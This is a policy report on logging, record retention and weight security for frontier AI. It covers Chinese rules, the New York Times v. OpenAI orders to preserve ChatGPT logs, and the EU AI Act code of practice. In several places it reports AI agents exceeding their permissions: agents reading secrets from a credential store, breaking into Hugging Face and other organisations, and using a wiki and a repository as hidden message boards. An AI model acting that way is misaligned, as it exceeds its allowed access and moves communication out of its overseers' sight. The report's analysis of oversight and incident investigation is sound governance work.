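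Article 11 of China's interim measures on generative AI requires providers to keep users' inputs and usage records confidential and forbids them to retain or share these illegally, according to a 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis. The article limits retention more than it requires it, though providers can still hand over records when the law requires them to. Under China's 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content, a provider that gives a user content without a visible AI label must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

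These record-keeping rules do not form a system for securing model weights. Convergence Analysis found that China's AI rules, as of 2024, set no specific requirements for protecting weights.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the July 2026 incident, in which the first stray file was 91 days old when OpenAI opened its investigation. It would be too short for many intrusions by states, which RAND says usually last for years before anyone discovers them. An investigator might find the final transfer of the weights in the remaining logs but not how the intruder got in.

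The main objection to the Chinese model is that officials can use the same access for surveillance. A record that links an account to a time and an action helps the police find a hacker or someone who criticised the government. The duty to assist covers national security as well as crime, and the article itself neither requires a court order nor limits the help officials may request. Convergence Analysis adds that storing user data in mainland China, as the law requires, gives the government more direct ways to access it.

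AI logs make this worse because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and plans. Longer retention gives a future government a larger archive to search, whatever the government that set the rule intended. Supporters of access can rightly answer that an authority needs records to investigate a serious incident, but it doesn't necessarily need every user's conversations. A theft of weights, for example, leaves traces mainly in staff accounts and machine logs.

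### Storing a trillion tokens a day

Companies sometimes object that they can't afford to store so much data. A hypothetical AI provider whose prompts and answers total one trillion tokens a day would produce 4 terabytes of text a day, at four bytes per token.

| Retention period | Existing example | Text to store |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | OpenAI's default for abuse-monitoring logs | 0.12 petabytes |
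| 6 months | Network logs in China | 0.73 petabytes |
| 3 years | Brokers' communications | 4.4 petabytes |
| 6 years | Brokers' core ledgers | 8.8 petabytes |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 8.8 petabytes would cost about $2.1 million a year, or $4.2 million with a full backup. If the provider earned $1 per million tokens, it would take in $1 million a day. Keeping two copies of six years of text would therefore cost about four days' revenue each year, before any savings from compression.

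Reasoning traces could double the volume. If answers make up 200 billion of the trillion tokens, and the model writes five tokens of reasoning for each token of answer, the traces add another trillion tokens, or 4 terabytes a day.

The volume of an agent's logs depends on how the developer writes them. An agent typically rereads its whole history at every step. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 5.05 million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. Saving the full input at every step would take about 20 megabytes, while saving only the new text would take 0.4 megabytes, and investigators could still rebuild the full inputs from it.

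Tool calls need little space if the log keeps only short records of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for their agent recorder. At that size, a billion calls a day would add about half a terabyte. Ten million screenshots a day at half a megabyte each would add 5 terabytes, more than all the original text. With reasoning, tool calls and screenshots, the provider would store 13.5 terabytes a day and nearly 30 petabytes over six years. Storing one copy would cost about $7 million a year.

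A large developer can afford this, but finding the cause of a failure in such an archive is harder. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of failed multi-agent runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. A regulator that demanded all the logs would also need people and tools to read them.

### What an AI rule could borrow

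Separate retention periods for different kinds of records would also work well for AI developers. Records of who opened the weights or changed a permission take up little space and reveal almost nothing about customers, so a law could reasonably require developers to keep them for six years. It could set a much shorter period for ordinary conversations and a longer one for conversations the developer has flagged in connection with an incident. The SEC's requirement that brokers produce records on request would also suit AI developers, as would the named executive and the written promises from cloud companies.

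Other parts of the broker regime depend on institutions that AI lacks. An examiner can compare a broker's trades with the records of exchanges and other firms, but no outside party keeps a matching record of who read a weight file inside a developer's network. Examiners also know what a broker's books normally look like, while Ren and colleagues found that no supervisory text prescribes a record format for AI agents.

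The biggest difference between brokers' records and chatbot logs is that Rule 17a-4 mainly covers what brokers and their customers say about regulated business, whereas a chatbot's logs hold the private conversations of the general public. A law could therefore let inspectors see staff and machine logs on request but require a court order for users' conversations.

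## The 2025 court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those users had asked it to delete. The case concerned copyright, not safety, but it shows that a court order can override an AI company's deletion policy.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them in its answers. Logs of ChatGPT's answers could show how often this happens.

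### How the duty to preserve arises

In a US civil case, a company must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one, even without a court order. The company must then suspend routine deletion of that material, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The news organisations, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), cite court rulings from 2001 and 2003 for these principles in a motion for sanctions against OpenAI.

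This duty to preserve records overrides a company's deletion schedule, which is only its own policy. If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them.

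Relevance and proportionality limit the duty to preserve records. The records must bear on a claim or defence, and the burden of keeping them must be reasonable given what is at stake and what they would add to the evidence. These tests are fairly easy to apply to one manager's emails but much harder to apply to billions of conversations that nobody has read.

### The order and OpenAI's objections

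OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations permanently after 30 days. In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. Wang then directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The *Order* (Wang, 2025) applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

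The order did not reach every customer, as OpenAI explained to users that June.

| Service | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI had to keep deleted and temporary chats |
| Developers' interface (API), ordinary terms | OpenAI had to keep logs past 30 days |
| API with a zero-retention agreement | Exempt, since OpenAI stored nothing |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt |

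Within two days, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. In its letter, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted logs would add nothing, because it was keeping tens of billions of others.

Wang refused in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) on 16 May. The order relied on a hypothetical user who had found a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying. That user might hear of the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything, and the retained logs would then no longer be a fair sample.

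As a hypothetical example, suppose users delete 1% of a million conversations, and ChatGPT copied an article in 1 of every 1,000 deleted conversations but only 1 of every 100,000 retained ones. The 10,000 deleted conversations would contain about ten copies, and so would the 990,000 retained conversations. Anyone who sampled only the retained logs would miss about half the copying.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The inference is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and neither judge had figures on how many users deleted chats for each reason.

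A proposed order from June 2025, in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025), would have had the parties compare a sample of deleted logs with a sample of retained ones, and would have lifted the preservation order if the two did not differ materially. OpenAI later searched some logs for a court-ordered sampling exercise, but the results are redacted in the public version of the sanctions motion, so outsiders can't tell whether the deleted conversations were worth keeping.

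Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had told the parties in May that the order was "not forever". The continuing duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, and OpenAI could resume its usual deletion practices. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

### The orders to hand over conversations

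A preservation order stops deletion but gives the other side no right to read the saved conversations, so the news organisations also needed a production order. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. They then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step.

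OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the matching conversations. Wang rejected this and on 7 November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing details that could identify users. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant logs.

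Stein affirmed the production order on 5 January 2026. He agreed with Wang that logs without any copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Wang had relied on three safeguards for users: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the logs (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Stein added that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

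The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. So the parties spent most of the next year disputing evidence that excluded the conversations OpenAI had kept against its users' wishes. That weakens the case for having kept them all, although Wang could not have known this in May.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter against reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations say OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 for its own tests. A retention limit on the main log would not by itself cover copies like these.

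#### Whether OpenAI obeyed

In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these are about 1.7 million conversations, or just under 9% of the sample, though the plaintiffs put the total at 10%. They also accuse OpenAI of making tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them on at least 24 occasions since the suit began.

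OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In May 2025 it told Wang that it was taking what steps it could to comply, but at a hearing in February 2026 she said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether it had done so. In August it accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

The main copyright question was still undecided in November 2026. Both sides had asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, as Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

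### The conflict with data-protection law

Keeping everyone's deleted chats in case a few contain evidence is hard to reconcile with two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 sets out the principle of storage limitation, under which a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on.

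Article 17 has exceptions for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and for data that EU or member state law requires a company to keep. An American court order does not fall under the second exception. OpenAI could still have relied on the first, but it would have had to explain why the legal claims required millions of unread chats. Article 48 also restricts companies from handing over data merely because a foreign court demands it. Wang's order left OpenAI to resolve these questions.

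A legislature could avoid much of the conflict. If an EU law required developers to keep specified logs for a fixed and proportionate period, that law would create the obligation that Article 17 recognises. A Californian law could not do this for a developer's European users. A state that wants long retention would do better to limit it to records that contain no customer data, or to exempt users abroad.

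### Stored conversations as a target

Keeping deleted chats to comply with the order increased the amount an intruder could steal. Under OpenAI's normal deletion process, an intruder could take at most about 30 days of deleted chats. If OpenAI had fully complied, by 26 September 2025 it would have held 166 days' worth, including the 30 days of chats already awaiting deletion when the order arrived. That is about five and a half times as many chats, assuming users deleted them at a steady rate. These chats were also probably more sensitive than average, because people had chosen to delete them.

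The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext. They are partly right, because OpenAI already stored tens of billions of ordinary conversations that an intruder could steal even without the order. But the argument that preserved logs could be stolen doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was sincere. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents read secrets from its credential store, which suggests that a promise to store logs securely deserves some scepticism.

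People also seek archived conversations for other purposes. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to the authors suing it in a related case, according to a December filing by OpenAI (2025). In a separate music copyright case, Anthropic had offered five million exchanges without filtering them for relevance, and the news organisations cited this in support of their own request. Police forces and divorce lawyers may also want conversations, and a company that has deleted them can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over.

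### Narrower ways to keep evidence

#### Separating security logs from conversations

Keeping security logs for years does little harm to privacy, but they can't replace conversations in every investigation. In the copyright case, any copying would be in the text of the conversations. Similarly, if someone uses a model to plan an attack, the security log may show when the account was active but not what the person asked.

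#### Keeping only flagged conversations

The news organisations also discussed a narrower order, under which OpenAI would keep only the conversations that contained their articles. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it had no existing technology for this. According to the sanctions motion, that was false because OpenAI had already searched conversation logs for specific content, including the examples in the Times's complaint. Whoever is right, a regulator that asks for selective retention needs a way to check what the developer's tools can do.

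Flags should work better for safety than for copyright, since developers already use them to detect abuse. But flags catch only what their designers expected, so keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations would help show what the flags miss. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a new kind of misuse, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples.

A sample can teach copyright lawyers a lot by showing how often something happens, but it is much less useful to incident investigators, who usually need a specific record. A sample of 20 million logs out of 20 billion contains one in a thousand, so it would almost certainly miss the conversation that explains an incident.

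#### De-identification

An AI tool made 19 billion redactions in OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions five weeks later, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

Removing too little information from chats leaves people identifiable. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, argues that with a little work, someone can trace much of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with the users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Chats are usually longer than searches, and a person's job, town and illness may identify them without a name.

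De-identification can also remove information that safety investigators need, such as the fact that ten suspicious conversations came from one account. A developer could preserve that link by replacing each account identifier with a code and storing the key separately, but the data would still be personal data under the GDPR.

#### Sealed storage

A developer could encrypt the preserved conversations and let investigators open only those that a court names. It should not hold the only key or control the investigators' equipment. Earlier in the copyright case, OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data only on its own machines. The plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results on one machine. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested the change that caused the loss and that no underlying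 data had disappeared.

Encryption does not prevent deletion, so the archive would also need tamper-evident logging. If OpenAI had filed a hash of its log index with the court on 13 May 2025 and updated it daily, the parties could have determined which records later went missing instead of arguing about it for more than a year.

#### Short default periods that a trigger extends

A litigation hold already works this way, but the company has to apply it. The news organisations asked for an order on 13 January 2025 and got one 120 days later, on 13 May. OpenAI's deletion period was 30 days, so a chat that a user deleted on the day of the request was gone by mid-February.

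A safety rule could start the hold automatically when a developer detects a theft of weights or reports a critical safety incident. The hold would cover the accounts and systems involved and lapse after, say, 90 days unless an authority justified renewing it. This would preserve recent evidence while protecting most users' privacy. However, logs may be deleted before an incident is discovered, so the default retention period has to be longer than incidents usually take to detect. For the logs of OpenAI's internal agents, 30 days would have been too short in July 2026. Those logs contain few customer secrets, so keeping them longer by default would reduce privacy only slightly.

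### From a copyright case to a safety rule

The wording "all output log data" was simple but left almost everything else open to dispute. A retention rule for safety should name the records and accounts it covers and set an end date. It should also require developers to be able to search the records within a fixed time, because a developer could keep an offline archive for years and still be unable to answer an investigator's urgent question. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee told the court that he knew of no earlier effort to retrieve individual conversations from the company's main offline storage.

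The case offers no evidence that keeping more conversations makes AI safer. It concerned what ChatGPT told its users, so the court had no reason to consider who had access to the weights or what agents did inside the company. The plaintiffs in a copyright suit could also tolerate an eight-month dispute over a sample, which would be too long while a stolen model was in use.

The rulings also do not settle how much a government may see. Stein let private parties read de-identified chats under a protective order. Giving a regulator a standing right to users' conversations would raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. The argument that users shared their chats voluntarily might not be enough to justify that access.

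## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the copyright case, a judge decided which records OpenAI had to keep. The EU AI Act settles part of that question in advance. Its clearest logging rule covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and isn't aimed at frontier developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which include security and incident reporting but no fixed period for keeping logs.

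### Logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and let both the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it works. The Act specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems can largely decide what to log.

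Providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26 must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law says otherwise. An authority can obtain a provider's logs by sending a reasoned request, without waiting for an incident.

If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, so each must keep the logs it controls. OpenAI supplies only the model and has no duty under Article 12, even if its servers hold the fullest record of the tool's prompts and the model's outputs.

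None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the CV tool. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. So there is no evidence yet of how well the EU's six-month rule works.

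### The duties on frontier models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

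Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions securing weights and servers, but the article doesn't define "adequate" or specify which attackers to defend against, which controls to use or which logs to keep.

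The details are in a voluntary code of practice published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. The full text is also on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the chapter's vice-chairs.

### Attackers and controls in the code

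The code calls a signatory's list of attackers its "Security Goal". The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and may do soon.

The code describes the non-state outsiders as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description closely matches OC3 in RAND's classification, so the minimum goal is roughly SL3. The insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, as well as AI models.

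The code requires a company to defend against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, though a leading developer could hardly claim not to. Even the compulsory minimum, which leaves these services out, may be hard to meet. If OpenAI and Anthropic are only at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported, at least one of them may be falling short of a goal it accepted in 2025.

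| Area | Controls the code lists |
|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | A registry of every device and location that stores them; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device; strong encryption in storage and transit; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate"; restricted access to buildings |
| Interfaces to the weights | Access only for authorised people and software, rechecked at least every six months; security review of the code; limits on output; few people with less protected access |
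| Insiders | Background checks; staff training; sandboxes (isolated environments) around models; checks for tampering with training data |
| Testing and detection | Outside security reviews; frequent red-teaming; rewards for reporting flaws; tests of staff integrity; intrusion detection on all networks and devices; a team that responds to alerts |

The code pairs each of these controls with an objective. A company may replace a listed control if it achieves the objective another way and justifies this in its Model Report. It gives this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it releases a model. The company must also explain in the report how its security compares with standards or guidance such as RAND's.

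Some of the controls, such as the registry of weights, are specific enough for an inspector to check. OpenAI missed one version of its research model when it shut the family down in July 2026, and a complete registry would probably have listed that version.

The code is less specific about other controls. It sets no figure for output limits or for how many people may have direct access to the weights, although RAND suggests figures for both. The code doesn't mention tamper-evident logs.

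The rules are also stricter about outside testing of models than about outside reviews of security. Signatories must normally have a model tested for dangerous capabilities by independent evaluators who don't depend on them financially. A company may skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. It needs outside reviews of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it usually decides that itself.

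#### When the protection may stop

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense as a general rule, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. If open models lag by as much as the Singapore Consensus estimates, a leading model could become exempt within about a year.

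However, the code doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. A closed model might be worse than an open one at coding but better at helping someone design a virus. A cautious company would keep protecting the closed model, but another could use the model's overall benchmark scores to justify no longer protecting it.

### Reporting deadlines and records

The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. Zacherl's edition gives them as follows:

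| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "not later than two days" |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | "not later than five days" |
| A person's death | "not later than 10 days" |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "not later than 15 days" |

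Each period starts when "the Signatories become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident, including the root cause and the inputs and outputs that contributed to it.

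In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July 2026, so its five-day deadline would have been 25 July, ten days earlier than under California's 15-day rule. The European period would probably not have started on 26 May or 27 June, when staff had noticed agents behaving oddly but the attack had not yet happened. Because the period depends on what a company knows, a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline.

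The code treats a situation that could have become a serious incident as a "near miss". Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, but a company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report after one. The alert of 27 June was arguably a near miss.

The five-day deadline may matter most for companies that haven't signed the code. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, damage to health, disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment, but it doesn't name security breaches. A non-signatory could argue that a theft of weights isn't reportable until someone uses them to cause harm, and by then the best chance of stopping the thieves may have passed.

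Signatories must keep documentation on incidents for at least five years, and descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. These long periods apply mainly to documents that a company writes about its models. The five-year rule arguably covers logs that the company gathers while investigating an incident, but it does not cover logs deleted before the company noticed the incident.

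The code's preamble warns that information leading up to an incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it. It says companies should therefore collect relevant information in advance, but the code sets no minimum period for keeping raw logs. The code mentions logging a model's inputs and outputs only as one example of how to monitor the model after release.

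### Who signed and what they gain

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

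Kaplan's second point has some basis, since the five-day deadline for breaches and the list of controls don't appear in Article 55. But Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office.

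The main benefit of signing the code is a ready-made way to show compliance. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as the default way to do this. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing isn't a safe harbour, because the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A harmonised European standard would give companies firmer legal protection than the code. Under Article 40, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The code is a stopgap until these standards exist for frontier models.

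### From an incident to access

An incident report gives the AI Office no new right to inspect a company. The Office can demand documents at any time, but it must meet further conditions before it can demand access to a model for an evaluation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

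| Power | What must happen first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | No incident needed; the Office may talk to the company first | Set in each request |
| Evaluate the model, with access to it (Article 92) | The Office consults the AI Board of member states, and either the documents were insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk | Set in each request |
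| Demand safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Usually a structured dialogue; for new safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious concern | No general limit |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | The Commission shares its preliminary findings and hears the company | No general limit |

The second route to an evaluation is the closest to an audit trigger. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office can then investigate without first finding the company's documents insufficient. The Office has no deadline for acting under either route.

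Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that someone has stolen its weights, and reports the theft on day 5. If the Office takes two weeks to send a request, the developer receives it on day 19 and has four weeks to answer, until day 47. The Office then spends two weeks reading the answer and consulting the Board, and gives the developer another two weeks to arrange access, so the evaluation begins on day 75. The Office could shorten all of these assumed periods in an emergency, but the law doesn't require it to.

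If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and nobody tells it to stop, the oldest surviving entry on day 75 will date from day 45, more than six weeks after the developer discovered the theft. The Office could prevent this by asking for the logs in its first request, because Article 91 covers any information the Office needs to assess compliance. However, Articles 91 to 93 don't expressly provide for a preservation order.

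The AI Office can access a model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Testing might show whether a stolen model can help with cyberattacks, but it wouldn't show who had copied the model. The Office would need access logs to find that out.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaches of the underlying duties. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is punishable in itself.

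### The first months of enforcement

The Commission received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies that day.

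Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies got a request, but the Commission didn't publish their names. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists both. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Office left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

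In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Other agents had used OpenAI's own software repository in a similar way. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported on time. On 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

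By mid-October the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. The formal requests matter because the Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers don't clearly count as such information.

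Euronews published its report 86 days after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. The Office had no formal powers for the first 13 of those days, but ten weeks after gaining them it was still asking for documents about the attack, which had lasted a few days.

The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, fine or recall under these powers, but officials have had some access to models by other means. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, though Stan reports that European officials had spent months seeking it. With the new powers, the Commission no longer has to depend on such offers, at least for models on the EU market.

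### Models that are still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu points out that the Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased model.

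There are two good replies. First, Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover anything before release. Second, some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product. This reply is narrower but harder to dismiss, because OpenAI couldn't describe Sol as unreleased. It might still say that its use of Sol in an internal test was research.

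The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories promise to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", and the code's controls on weights apply specifically to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. But a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's legal powers, so if the exemption applies, a signatory that breaks its promise might face no penalty.

This gap could grow if developers start keeping their best models for internal research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect. Such a model would be an especially attractive target for a foreign state, but the Act's security duty might never apply if the developer never released it. The EU could fix this by extending Article 55 to internal deployment.

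### Self-set goals and missing logs

Critics can fairly say that the EU has left the most important security decisions to the companies. Each signatory writes its own security goal and safety framework, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and decides which attackers to expect beyond those the code requires it to cover. A company that wants to avoid expensive defences has a reason to expect no additional attackers.

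The AI Office sees the reasoning behind these choices because companies must give it their unredacted frameworks and, except where national security law requires cuts, their unredacted Model Reports. It can therefore compare companies' security goals and ask why they differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. That seems right, and a regulator can enforce a written goal more easily than a requirement for "adequate" security.

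The Commission could also set a common minimum under Article 41, which lets it adopt its own specifications for frontier models if Europe's standards bodies refuse to write a standard or miss the deadline. A company that departed from those specifications would have to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The Commission could use the specifications to name state attackers or require egress limits without asking the EU's legislators to amend the Act.

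The lack of a general logging duty is harder to defend. Article 55 sets no retention period for logs, though it arguably requires developers to keep them, since a developer can't run a detection team or explain the root cause of an incident without them. A developer that deletes access logs after 30 days can still claim that its security was adequate. Common specifications could set a retention period for staff and machine logs, which would also ease the conflict with the GDPR.

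### The size of the AI Office

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit enforcing these rules had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the AI safety unit has more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds. With more than 30 companies receiving the first requests, the unit has little more than one person per company. RAND suggests that a single developer needs around 100 security staff to reach SL4.

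The comparison is a little unfair, because checking a company's defences takes fewer people than running them. The Office can also appoint outside experts and draw on its scientific panel and ENISA. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission said in July that it was expanding the Office.

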